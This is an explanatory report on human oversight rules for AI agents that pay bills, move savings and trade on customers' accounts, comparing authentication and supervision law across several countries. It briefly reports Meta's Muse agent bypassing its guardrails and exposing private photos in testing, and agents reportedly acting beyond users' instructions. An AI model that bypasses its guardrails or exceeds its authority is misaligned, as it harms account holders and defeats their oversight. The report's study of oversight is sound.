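# Human Oversight Requirements for AI Agents That Act on Other People's Accounts

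## Agents, accounts and the ways a human can oversee them

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human input at each step. Some agents now act on other people's accounts by paying bills, moving savings, placing trades and filling in checkout pages. Human oversight means having a person approve actions beforehand, watch the agent run, or review what it did. Legal requirements depend on the country, the kind of account and who supplies the software, and many of the relevant rules predate such software.

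Software has handled money without asking for years. Trading programs buy and sell within fixed limits, and standing orders pay the rent with nobody watching. Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025), in *The Next Wave Arrives*, a market survey for the nonprofit FinRegLab, say AI agents differ in how little the user has to specify. An agent can take a high-level goal, gather new information and work out the steps, perhaps with no further human involvement. They grade agents from reactive ones, which respond to fixed commands and retain nothing, through proactive ones, which form strategies, to adaptive ones, which keep learning from results. Companies also use the word "agent" for chatbots that only give advice and cannot move anyone's money.

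### Three parties, two arrangements

The account holder is the person whose money or affairs the agent manages. The account provider is the bank, broker or platform that keeps the account. The agent provider is the company that supplies the agent.

Often the account provider and the agent provider are the same firm. For example, a broker may run a customer's portfolio by algorithm, or a bank may offer a tool that moves spare cash into savings. JPMorgan Chase is building such a tool, named Smart Cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. The firm chose the software and can read its logs, limit what it does and switch it off. It also holds a licence, so a regulator can question it.

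Alternatively, the customer can bring her own agent by signing up with a technology company and giving its software access to her bank account. The crudest method is to give it her password. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, the bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent that logs in this way from the customer, and the agent has all her permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) lists several more refined methods. Card networks have announced single-purpose tokens that replace the card details and carry spending limits. A pre-funded wallet lets the agent spend up to a capped budget. An agent can also pay directly from the account through open banking interfaces, which let outside companies read account data or start payments with the customer's consent.

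When a customer uses her own agent on her bank account, nobody is well placed to oversee it. The bank can refuse a payment but does not know what she asked the agent to do. The agent's provider does know, but may not hold a financial licence. The customer is the only person both can reach, but she got the agent to avoid being interrupted.

### A household to test the rules on

Ruth, an invented account holder, has a current account, a savings account at another bank, a small holding in an index fund and a credit card. Her agent pays the bills, including about $140 a month for electricity. It keeps $2,000 in the current account and moves anything above that to savings. It also buys $200 of fund units each month and disputes card charges that look wrong, such as $60 from a gym she has left.

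These jobs carry different risks, though they look much the same on a phone screen. The bill payment goes to somebody else and may be hard to get back. The transfer to savings keeps the money in Ruth's name, so the usual worst case is an overdraft. National Law Review puts interest at roughly 0.1 percent on the average US checking account and 3.3 to 5 percent on the alternatives, so $8,000 of idle cash earns $8 a year in checking and between $264 and $400 elsewhere. The fund purchase is an investment decision, and a firm that makes such decisions for customers comes under a separate body of law. In the gym dispute, the agent makes an accusation in Ruth's name without moving any money, and the card issuer decides the matter, quite possibly with its own software.

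### When the human acts

Suppose that one month the agent reads an electricity invoice for $1,400 with bank details it has never used before. The decimal point may be in the wrong place, or a fraudster may have written the invoice.

Under prior approval, a human must agree before the action takes effect. The agent prepares the payment, Ruth's phone shows the payee, the amount and the new bank details, and no money leaves until she agrees. Few people want to do this for every bill, so a common variant combines a standing authority (permission given once for many later actions within stated limits) with approval triggers, the conditions on which the agent must stop and ask. If Ruth has authorised bills of up to $200 to known payees, the agent pays the ordinary $140 bill without asking her, but must ask about the $1,400 bill because it falls outside both limits.

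Under live supervision, somebody at the bank or the agent provider watches the agents run and can step in, but nobody holds Ruth's payment for inspection. The watcher may have thousands of households on one screen and has to notice an unusual payment before it settles. Usually the watcher also has a kill switch, a control that halts the system at once. It can stop the next wrong payment, but by then Ruth's $1,400 has already gone. The switch is far more useful if a fault has made the agent misread everybody's invoices on the same morning.

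Review on request starts with a complaint. Ruth sees her balance two days later and asks for an explanation. A human then re-examines what the software did and can overturn the decision, though that may not bring the money back. This works only if Ruth notices the problem and somebody kept a record. It suits the gym dispute better, because if the issuer's software rejects her claim, she can ask for a person to look at it, and the delay will have done her little harm.

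The accountable person is a named human who answers to the regulator for the system and may never see any of the bills. In Ruth's case, this executive decided months earlier that the agent could pay a new payee without asking, and would have to explain that decision if the regulator asked. Freshfields points out that senior managers in the UK remain responsible for understanding and reducing AI risks in their own areas, even if their firm neither builds nor licenses an agent.

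A firm can use all of these together. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, through which national financial authorities coordinate, thought it more important to retain overall accountability. That is understandable for a bank, since no staff could read a million payments a day, but it is less reassuring for Ruth, because an executive's accountability does not stop $1,400 from leaving her account.

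Any of these forms of oversight can be nominal, with a human involved only as a formality. Oversight is meaningful when the overseer has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome. If Ruth's phone shows only "Bill ready. Approve?", her prior approval is nominal because she lacks the information to judge the bill.

### "In the loop", "on the loop", "in command"

Lawyers, bankers and engineers mostly use a different vocabulary, built around a "loop" of machine decisions. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation draft that the Financial Stability Board issued in June 2026, gives one careful set of definitions.

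| Form of oversight | Nearest common phrase | Meaning in the FSB's June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Human in the loop | A human approves every decision the AI makes |
| Live supervision | Human on the loop | A human steps in periodically, or only where necessary |
| Kill switch | Kill switch | Humans can halt or constrain the system, from full shutdown to a gradual handover |
| Review on request | Contestability | Customers can appeal against an output and get redress |
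| Accountable person | Human in command | A human decides how much autonomy the system has and sets its guardrails |

A human "on the loop" may check in occasionally or wait for an alert, so a firm can use the phrase when nobody is watching live. A human "in command" sets limits, but may or may not also answer to a regulator.

A worse problem with "in the loop" is that it doesn't specify whose human is meant. The FSB's example is the approval of a health insurance claim, where the human is presumably on the insurer's staff. Freshfields uses the same phrase for a customer who checks and confirms her agent's proposed payment. Ruth's tap on her phone would not satisfy a rule that requires a trained employee, and a bank employee's approval would not satisfy one that requires the payer's consent.

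### How binding a rule is

"Banks must keep a human in the loop" could be a report of a statute or of somebody's advice.

Legislatures pass statutes, and courts enforce them. Agencies or ministers make binding regulations under powers granted by statute. In the EU, however, a regulation is itself legislation and applies directly in every member state. Strong customer authentication, the EU and UK requirement that a payer prove their identity with two independent factors, is a binding rule, so a bank cannot drop it because an agent has trouble completing it.

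Supervisory guidance explains what a regulator expects. OCC (2021), a final rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, codified the position that regulations have the force of law and guidance does not. Singapore's position is similar. According to Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*, a firm that departs from the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines commits no offence and faces no civil penalty, but the authority may consider the departure when it assesses the firm's risk. Regulators in most places can probably do the same. Banks usually follow guidance because they have an ongoing relationship with their supervisor.

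Guidance also tends to rest on binding rules. On 19 October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good practice with AI, including meaningful human oversight rather than box-ticking. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* explains that the authority proposed no new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones. The examples are not binding, but a supervisor may well use them when deciding whether a firm has breached the Consumer Duty, the binding requirement to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

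Industry bodies also make rules, which bind members because the members signed up to them. Whether a document is binding can depend on its label. Under the rulebook of the Singapore exchange SGX, "Directives" and "Regulatory Notices" bind members, while "Practice Notes" are only guidelines on how to apply a rule.

Contract terms bind only the parties, but they can determine who bears a loss. According to National Law Review, Wells Fargo's online terms, in effect since 24 November 2026, treat every transaction that a customer's agent starts as authorised by the customer. Under those terms, Ruth authorised the $1,400. Courts would have to decide whether such a term holds up against the statutes that protect payers, since parties cannot always waive statutory protections by contract.

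Much of the prior approval that people encounter today comes from product design. Quick and colleagues report that in 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent needed the user's approval for a purchase and was trained to refuse bank transfers. A company can change such a design in its next update.

Recommendations from international bodies fall outside this order. The FSB's draft states on its front page that the board's activities and decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations. The final version appeared on 15 October 2026, and CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The "must" applies to the agent, not the firm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes the practices as a toolkit that firms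 can tailor. They become legally binding only where a national authority writes them into its own rules.

### Why autumn 2026

In September 2025, Quick and colleagues found that uses depending on consumer adoption still generally lagged behind those that firms drove themselves. On 8 September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent for the general public. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it can open a browser, fill out forms, negotiate, and keep working after the user closes the app. Muse was available only in the US at first, with a free basic version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026).

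Muse is built to ask for the user's approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and it keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do. A separate agent, the Sentinel, controls what Muse can send to the internet and asks the user for permission "when needed". Software therefore partly decides when to involve a human, so the protection depends on how reliable that software is. Khaleej Times also reports that Meta employees who tested Muse found serious security flaws. In one case, the agent bypassed its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos after being asked to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party.

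Within six weeks, several of the largest US banks had either barred outside agents from logging in as the customer or made customers bear the risk of using them. There was little evidence of harm. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* describes agents that reportedly attempted actions beyond their users' instructions, but found no confirmed reports of customers losing money as a result. There was also no agreement on who would pay for such losses. At a Senate hearing in November, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for assistant secretary of the Treasury, who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorised transfer from a consumer's account. According to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*, Jurata called the question "incredibly timely" and took no position.

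## Approval of each payment by the account holder

Strong customer authentication is the closest thing in European law to a rule that the account holder must approve each payment. The EU adopted it in 2015 to stop fraudsters from spending with stolen passwords and card numbers. An agent that pays on its owner's instructions is a different problem. We can see how the rule treats such an agent by imagining that Ruth lives in Dublin and has the same bills in euros.

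### Two factors, one amount, one payee

Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), the EU's main payments law, Ruth's bank must authenticate her when she logs in to her account online, starts an electronic payment, or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the procedure.

When an account holder sends €140 to her electricity company, the bank asks for two of three kinds of proof: knowledge (something only she knows, such as a PIN), possession (something only she has, such as her phone) and inherence (something she is, such as a fingerprint). The two must be independent, so that a thief who gets one does not automatically get the other. Once both are verified, the bank's system generates a single-use code. Most people never see the code, because the app handles it in the background during the fingerprint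 prompt.

For a remote payment, the bank must also tell Ruth the amount and the payee, and the code works only for that amount and payee. Lawyers call this dynamic linking. It gives Ruth more information than "Bill ready. Approve?" With the suspicious invoice, she would see €1,400 and a payee's name before any money left her account. She would not see last month's bill, so she would still have to remember that her electricity normally costs a tenth of the invoiced amount.

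The account holder may get a further warning. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) notes that since October 2025 euro-area banks have had to offer a check of the payee's name on euro transfers. A fraudster's account in another name should fail the check. But if the agent fills in the payment form, it may be the only one to read the warning.

A payer can also approve a batch of payments at once, in which case the code is tied to the total and to the listed payees. Ruth's agent could collect all her bills on the first of the month and ask for her approval once, though a wrong bill is easier to miss inside a total.

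### When the bank may skip it

The same regulation lists exemptions. These matter most for a household's online payments:

| Exemption | Condition | What Ruth's agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | Up to €30, and since the last authentication either no more than €100 in total or no more than five payments | Make a few small purchases |
| Recurring payment | Same amount to the same payee; she authenticates when she sets up or changes the series | Pay a fixed subscription |
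| Trusted payee | She has put the payee on a list through her bank, and authenticated to do so | Pay the electricity company any amount |
| Own accounts | Both accounts are in her name at the same bank | Move spare cash to savings there |
| Low fraud risk | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the bank's fraud rate, with nothing unusual about the payment | Pay most household bills |

The bank decides whether to apply these exemptions, and Ruth cannot insist on any of them. The bank has a reason to use them sparingly, because under PSD2 it generally bears the loss if it skips strong authentication and the payment turns out to be unauthorised.

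The low-risk exemption looks like the most useful for an agent, since it covers varying amounts and new payees, but a bank can use it only while its fraud rate stays low. To waive authentication on credit transfers of up to €500, the bank must keep fraud on its remote credit transfers at or below 0.005 percent of their value, or five cents in every €1,000. For transfers of up to €100 the ceiling is 0.015 percent. Card payments have higher ceilings, from 0.01 percent at €500 to 0.13 percent at €100. The rate covers every remote payment of that type over 90 days, whether or not the customer authenticated, and a bank that exceeds the ceiling for two consecutive quarters must stop using the exemption in that range. A run of agent fraud could therefore end the exemption for a bank's other customers too.

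The bank must also find nothing unusual about the individual payment. Warning signs include abnormal spending or behaviour, an abnormal location, and unusual information about the device or software. An agent working from a data centre in another country at four in the morning could show all of these signs while doing exactly what Ruth asked. Banks could learn to recognise agents that follow their users' instructions, but they would first need to know that an agent was making the payment.

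The trusted-payee list has the opposite weakness. It helps prevent payments to the wrong person, but it sets no limit on the amount, so it does very little to prevent payments of the wrong size.

### Can the agent do the authenticating?

The law firm Ashurst considers authentication necessary in both the EU and the UK when an AI agent initiates a payment for a payer or sets up a mandate for later payments, unless an exemption or exclusion applies. The bank must authenticate the payer, in this case Ruth.

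An agent that knows the account holder's password and can read her text messages can often approve a payment for her by typing in the code. It looks much less certain that the law allows this. A password that she has shared is no longer something only she knows. The bank must ensure that only she is associated with her credentials, and PSD2 requires her to take reasonable steps to keep them safe. The two factors are also no longer independent, because anyone who hijacks the agent gets both at once.

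Whether software can authenticate a payment for an account holder is not settled. One reasonable argument is that it can, because employees already authenticate payments for companies. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the bank knows an employee acts for the company and gives her a login of her own, whereas an agent uses the account holder's login. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) listed authentication among the open questions in March, along with liability and how to classify the service, when agent payments in the EU were still pilots.

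The more likely reading is that a human must be present whenever authentication happens, and the agent can do everything before and after. Many payments need no authentication, so this reading would not require a human to be present for every payment.

### Approving once for many payments

The oldest way to avoid approving each payment is to let the payee collect the money. With a direct debit or a merchant-initiated transaction, the account holder gives a mandate at the start, and a payee such as an electricity company or streaming service then charges the account. The account holder takes no part in these later charges, so the bank has nobody to authenticate.

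In exchange for not approving each payment in advance, Ruth gets stronger rights afterwards. Under PSD2 she has eight weeks to ask for her money back if the mandate didn't fix the amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. For direct debits in euros she doesn't need a reason. EU law has therefore already replaced prior approval with something like review on request, at least for payments that the payee starts. Ruth can claim back €1,400 that the electricity company takes by mistake, but this refund right does not apply if her own agent sends the money by mistake.

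Some in the industry would like to treat agents' payments as merchant-initiated transactions, which are not triggered by any specific action of the payer. *Agentic checkout beyond the hype*, from the consultancy Reply, describes merchant-initiated card payments that rest on the customer's explicit consent to what the agent may do. This works for a subscription that the agent manages, but it works badly for shopping, because an agent that picks out a pair of shoes and presses "buy" is acting on the payer's side. If the agent's act counts as the payer's, the merchant did not initiate the payment, and if it doesn't, it is hard to say who placed the order.

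Technology companies and card networks are developing a different approach, in which the customer signs a digital authorisation for the agent to carry. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, the user approves a purchase by signing a "mandate" with a cryptographic key, so that a merchant or card issuer can check later what the user agreed to. If Ruth is present, she signs the finished basket, with the shop and the price fixed. If she will be away, she signs instructions beforehand, such as running shoes for no more than €120 before Friday, and the agent buys when it finds a pair that meets them. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, mainly lets a shop distinguish an approved agent from a malicious bot, and does not settle what Ruth approved.

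The signed basket fits dynamic linking well because it has one payee and one amount, and Ruth has seen both. The remaining question is whether her bank (or a company working for it under contract) checked two proper factors when she signed. The advance instructions fit poorly because there is no payee or exact amount when she signs them on Monday. Card payments offer a narrow option. If the payer agrees to the exact sum that the merchant may block, as happens with hotels, the code can be tied to that sum. Ruth could authenticate a €120 block at one named shop, but not at whichever shop turns out cheapest, and finding that shop was her reason for having the agent.

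A signature is good evidence of what the customer wanted and could decide a dispute, but it is not an exemption under current EU rules.

### The Payment Services Regulation

The EU is about to replace these rules with the Payment Services Regulation, which comes with a third directive on licensing. As of early December 2026, the regulation has not been published in the EU's Official Journal and is not yet law. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted the text on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Parliament's economic affairs committee has since backed it by 45 votes to two, and The Paypers gives 14 December as the indicative date for the full vote. Parliament could still amend or reject the text, but only with an absolute majority of its members.

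Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expected the regulation to be published in the second half of 2026, with compliance required in the first half of 2028. Publication now looks more likely in early 2027. Most of the rules apply 21 months after entry into force, so they would apply from late 2028 or the first weeks of 2029.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in its April compromise text, contains no rules specific to AI agents. It defines an "agent" as somebody who provides payment services on behalf of a payment institution. The articles on authentication do not mention AI, and the one recital that does encourages banks to use it to detect fraud. The definitions are still broad enough to cover payments made by an AI agent, since a payment order may come from the payer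 "or on his behalf", and a payer is a person who "places or allows" a payment order.

The basic test still requires two factors and, for remote payments, a link to the amount and payee. The text also requires the bank to authenticate the customer when she remotely orders a new payment token or raises her spending limits. Ruth would therefore have to authenticate when her bank issues a card network's agent token, and again to raise the agent's spending limit.

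The most useful change for standing authority is a new article, numbered 85a in April, on recurring credit transfers of varying amounts. Ruth's agreement with the payee fixes how often the payee may request money and in what circumstances the amount can change. She authenticates once, when she tells her bank to honour the agreement, and the bank then pays each request without involving her again. She keeps refund rights like those for merchant-initiated payments. The article applies as soon as the regulation enters into force, so it could be usable in early 2027, well before nearly all the regulation's other provisions.

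The European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, will rewrite the exemptions and has a year from entry into force to submit drafts. It must base them on fraud risk, the amount or recurrence of the payment, the payment channel, or whether the payer is a consumer, and it must take account of technological neutrality. An exemption for agents with a signed and capped mandate could probably fit within those criteria, but nobody has promised one.

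Banks will also have to offer a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw the open banking permissions they have given. Ruth could use it to end an agent's access, but only if the agent connected through open banking and not with her password.

### Britain, India and the United States

The UK kept the EU's authentication rules when it left the EU, with the thresholds restated in pounds. In its National Payments Vision of November 2024, the government proposed moving the detail into the Financial Conduct Authority's own rules, so that the regulator could set outcomes and let firms choose their methods. It is not yet clear how this will affect agents. The law firm Pinsent Masons, quoted in Glenbrook's *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like*, expects new rules on consent because the existing ones "were designed for human-initiated payments". Solicitors Journal's *Agentic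 AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* reports that some platforms have already restricted agents, while others have changed their fraud and chargeback practices to allow them.

India also requires a second factor, but relaxes the rule more simply. The Reserve Bank of India's directions of September 2025 require at least two factors for digital payments, with listed exemptions. For recurring payments, the customer authenticates when she sets up the mandate, and needs to approve later charges only if they exceed a threshold set by the Reserve Bank. The Reserve Bank raised that threshold to 15,000 rupees (a little over $150) in 2022, and to 100,000 rupees in 2023 for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. The customer gets a notice at least 24 hours before each charge and can opt out. The amount may vary between charges, which the EU's exemption for recurring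 payments does not allow.

US law imposes no general duty to authenticate each consumer payment. The banking agencies' 2021 guidance recommends multi-factor authentication where a bank judges that the risk warrants it. But Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, requires the consumer to sign or similarly authenticate a standing authorisation for debits that recur at regular intervals. If the amount will vary, the consumer must get ten days' notice, but can agree to be notified only when the amount falls outside a set range. Whether a payment counts as authorised when the consumer's agent got it wrong is a separate question of liability.

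### The electricity bill

If Ruth's bill is €140 every month, she doesn't need an agent. She can set up a standing order and authenticate once, and the exemption for recurring payments covers the later ones.

If the bill is €131 in May and €142 in June, the recurring exemption does not apply because the amounts differ. The agent can still pay without asking Ruth for approval if she has put the company on her trusted list or the bank treats the payment as low risk. Otherwise, she has to approve the payment on her phone every month. A direct debit would avoid this, as would an arrangement under the new article 85a if the electricity company offers one.

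Whether Ruth is asked to approve the €1,400 bill depends on what went wrong and whose rules apply. In the EU, if a fraudster has supplied new bank details, Ruth must authenticate the payment because the payee is not on the trusted list and the amount is over €500, so she has a fair chance of noticing. If the genuine company has misplaced a decimal point and its usual details are on the list, the trusted-payee exemption would let the agent send all €1,400 unless the bank's own monitoring caught the error. An Indian mandate would have stopped the same charge because it is far above 15,000 rupees. In the US, federal law would not require anyone to ask Ruth first, and she would depend on whatever approval triggers the agent's maker had built in.

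### "Keep my balance above 500 and save the rest"

This instruction sounds safer, as the money never leaves Ruth's name. It is harder to fit into the rules.

The agent first has to see the balance. If it does this through a licensed account information service, Ruth authenticates the first time and every 180 days after that. In between, the service may check her account up to four times a day without her asking, unless it has agreed on a higher limit with the bank.

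Suppose Ruth's pay brings her balance to €2,300, and the agent then has to move €1,800 to her savings. The amount changes each month, so the recurring exemption does not apply, and it is too large for the low-risk exemption. The exemption for transfers between a customer's own accounts applies only when one bank holds both, and Ruth's savings are at another bank. Article 85a also fits poorly, because it requires a request from the payee under an agreement with the payer, and Ruth is both. The remaining option is the trusted list, if her bank offers it. She can add her savings account, authenticate once, and let the agent transfer any amount.

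A 2021 decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority required the country's largest banks to support "variable recurring payments" for moving money between a customer's own accounts. The customer authenticates once, setting a maximum for each payment and for each period, and the service then sets the amount of each transfer within those limits. This is perhaps the clearest legal form of standing authority in any of the countries covered in this report.

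In June 2026, the Euro Banking Association (a trade body, not the regulator with the same initials) listed an "agentic cashflow optimiser" among the five most promising uses of AI agents (EBA, 2026). It also called for human checkpoints on critical decisions and explicit limits on what an agent may decide.

Asking Ruth to approve each payment would not help much here. Suppose €900 of rent leaves by direct debit two days after the sweep. Her phone shows €1,800 going to her own savings account. The amount and destination are correct, so she approves, but the mistake is in the agent's forecast, which the approval screen does not show. By Thursday she is €400 overdrawn. She may have to move the money back herself. Her agent may have no open banking access to the savings account, because the new regulation's definition of a payment account excludes savings accounts that cannot send money to third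 parties.

In the US, Hello Digit sold an app whose algorithm decided how much to move from customers' checking accounts into savings. The company promised that these transfers would not cause overdrafts, but they did, and in August 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined it $2.7 million.

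## A qualified human behind automated investment management

Ruth's agent also buys $200 of units in an index fund every month. If she chose the fund and the amount, the agent is only carrying out her order. If the agent chooses the fund or decides when to sell, someone is managing her investments, which requires a licence in most countries. The licensed firm must check that the investments are suitable, meaning they fit her income, her goals and the losses she can afford.

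Software has managed investments for retail customers for well over a decade. A customer answers questions online, and the robo-adviser assigns her to one of a few model portfolios. Her initial agreement authorises it to trade for her without further approval. Requiring her to approve each trade would add little, since she hired the firm for judgement she doesn't have. Securities regulators therefore want the qualified human inside the firm, but they disagree about whether that person must review every customer or only the algorithm.

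### A human for every client in Canada

Canada asks for the most human involvement. The Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA) coordinate the provincial regulators. Their staff's *Guidance for Portfolio Managers Regarding Online Advice* (2015) describes the kind of online adviser that staff have been willing to register. Software collects the client's answers and usually proposes an investor profile and a model portfolio. An advising representative, an individually registered professional, then decides whether the firm knows enough about the client and whether the portfolio suits her.

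In the staff's view, a well-designed questionnaire will not let a client finish while her answers conflict, for example if she wants maximum growth but tolerates little risk. The system should prompt her to update her details at least once a year, and a representative must review every change. Between updates, the firm rebalances the account towards the portfolio that the representative approved, and the notice does not require a human to approve each trade.

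Most of these firms have a representative contact every client before the questionnaire is complete. Others do so only when the answers raise a concern, which amounts to an approval trigger. The CSA's staff want evidence from those firms that the trigger works, and may recommend limiting a firm to simple products such as exchange-traded funds.

Quebec's regulator, the AMF, said in *CSA provides guidance for portfolio managers* that it hoped the CSA notice would dispel the idea that Canada permits robo-advice "without a representative". The notice is only staff guidance, but staff review a firm's questionnaire and model portfolios before the firm can register, so a firm with a very different design has to persuade them first. The Alberta regulator's register lists no proposed amendments to the notice.

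### Australia, the EU and Hong Kong

Australian law lets a computer program give personal financial advice. When no individual gives the advice, the firm that offers the program must act in the client's best interests. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission explains what it expects of such firms in *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016).

Because there is no human adviser to train, ASIC requires the firm to have at least one responsible manager who meets the training standards for human advisers. It also expects the firm to employ someone who understands the "rationale, risks and rules" behind the algorithm, though not necessarily the code, and someone who can review the advice it produces. One person can fill both roles.

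A suitably qualified individual should then check a sample of the advice for compliance with the law. ASIC sets no sample size, but it expects reviewers to look at all the information and use their own judgement rather than treat the review as a "tick-a-box" exercise. They should review advice often at first, and more closely after any change to the algorithm. If they find an error that is likely to cause losses, the firm should stop giving advice until it has fixed the defect, then find and compensate the clients who lost money. The firm may also have to notify ASIC within 30 days.

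ASIC uses "must" for legal obligations and "should" or "expect" for what it regards as the normal way to meet them, so a firm could in principle replace the sampling with another method. ASIC's small updates to the guide in 2021 and 2022 did not change the review of sampled advice.

In the EU, a binding regulation under MiFID II, the main law on investment services, holds the firm fully responsible for suitability, however much of the work its software does. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has guidelines, revised with effect from October 2023, that closely resemble the Australian guide. Under them, staff should understand the algorithm's rationale, risks and rules and be able to review its output, and the firm should document its tests and be able to suspend the advice. Firms should also tell clients how far humans are involved and how to reach one. Firms and national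 regulators must make every effort to comply with the guidelines.

Under either approach, Ruth could go from questionnaire to portfolio without anybody at the firm reading her answers.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission took a stricter line in a November 2024 circular on generative language models. The circular classed investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses, and for these it told firms to have their own staff check the model's output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. The rule is stricter largely because a language model can make up facts, such as a fund's past returns, which an algorithm that only chooses among set portfolios cannot do. Conventional portfolio algorithms remain under the commission's older guidelines on online platforms, which are closer to Australia's approach.

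### American advisers and brokers

In the US, the rules depend on which licence the firm holds. Most robo-advisers register as investment advisers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. SEC staff guidance from February 2017 suggests that these firms tell clients how much human involvement to expect, for instance that employees oversee the algorithm but may not monitor every account. It also suggests that they test the code before launch, monitor it afterwards and supervise any outside company that wrote it. It does not call for a human to review each account. The guidance is not binding, but advisers have binding duties to serve their clients' interests, keep written compliance policies and appoint a chief compliance officer.

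One SEC rule limits the human role. Small advisers usually register with the states, but an online firm can register federally if it advises all its clients exclusively through an interactive website whose software generates the advice. The firm could lose that registration if an employee phoned a client with his own recommendations.

Brokers must follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body. FINRA Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system that fits its business. A registered principal (a licensed supervisor) must review the firm's transactions, but the firm may focus on the riskiest ones if it has a reasonable method for identifying them.

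FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* is much stricter. It applies when a broker has discretion, meaning the power to decide on trades without asking the customer. The customer must first give written authority to "a stated individual or individuals". The firm must then promptly approve each discretionary order in writing, and review the accounts often for trades that are too large or too frequent for the customer's means. Because the rule refers to orders already "entered", a supervisor can apparently approve an order shortly after it is placed, when the trade may already have gone through.

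The rule probably doesn't cover Ruth's monthly purchase, because it exempts discretion over only the time or price of an order for a definite amount of a named security. Her permission for that discretion lapses at the end of the day unless she signs and dates a written instruction extending it, so she would need to sign one for the monthly purchases. If her broker's own software chose the funds, however, the firm would be exercising discretion. Software is not an individual, so the firm would most likely have to name a person as the holder of the authority and treat the agent as that person's tool.

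FINRA (2015) asked for comments on a looser version of the rule. According to Chapman's *FINRA Proposes New Discretionary Accounts Transactions Rule* (2015), it would have let supervisors approve orders in bulk and exempted accounts that pay a flat or asset-based fee from the main requirements. The current text, last amended in 2019, contains neither change.

### What FINRA has done about agents

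FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), published in December, lists "AI agents acting autonomously without human validation and approval" first among the risks of agents. It also warns that agents may exceed the user's authority, and that their multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. It says only that firms "may wish to consider" whether agents raise new supervisory questions, such as where to place a human in the loop, how to track what the agents do and how to restrict them. The report neither forbids agents to act without approval nor relieves brokers of their obligations under Rule 3260.

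Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, followed up with a post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) dates to 27 January. Ruppert listed the kinds of agent that member firms were beginning to explore, including ones that generate trading strategies and execute the trades with "varying levels of human oversight". He noted that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. The post ends with a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements or interpretations of existing ones.

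No new rule on agents has followed. None of FINRA's *Notices* up to 30 November 2026 has a title that mentions AI agents or a change to Rule 3110 or 3260. The supervision items in the rulemaking agenda FINRA published in June concern branch offices and remote inspections.

FINRA wants to require less human approval of advertising. A principal must now approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. Mondaq's *FINRA Seeks To Modernize Rule 2210* (2026) describes a July proposal to let firms decide, under written risk-based procedures, which communications need that approval. Firms that skip it would have to train staff and keep checking communications afterwards. The proposal does not cover customers' orders, but a regulator willing to drop mandatory approval for advertisements seems unlikely to add it for agents.

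Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, told a conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reported that few firms had adopted clear policies on human oversight. Many may not yet feel the need, since FINRA found that its members used generative AI mostly to summarise documents. In a British survey described in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80 percent of the firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that humans make and carry out.

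### Betterment

Tax-loss harvesting means selling an investment that has fallen in price, so that the loss reduces the investor's tax bill, and usually buying a similar one in its place. It suits software well because it requires repeatedly checking every account for losses. Betterment, a large American robo-adviser, offered it as an automated service.

On 18 April 2023 the SEC (2023) announced that Betterment would pay a $9 million penalty, to be distributed to affected clients, to settle charges about its tax-loss harvesting service. In findings covering 2016 to 2019, the SEC said Betterment had changed how often the software scanned accounts without telling clients, and had not disclosed a programming constraint that affected some of them. It also found two coding errors that stopped the software from harvesting losses for some clients. Together these problems cost more than 25,000 accounts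 about $4 million in potential tax benefits. Betterment neither admitted nor denied the findings.

A supervisor who approved every order would have missed the coding errors, because the errors kept trades from taking place and left no orders to review. Clients were also unlikely to notice, since the average loss was about $160 an account.

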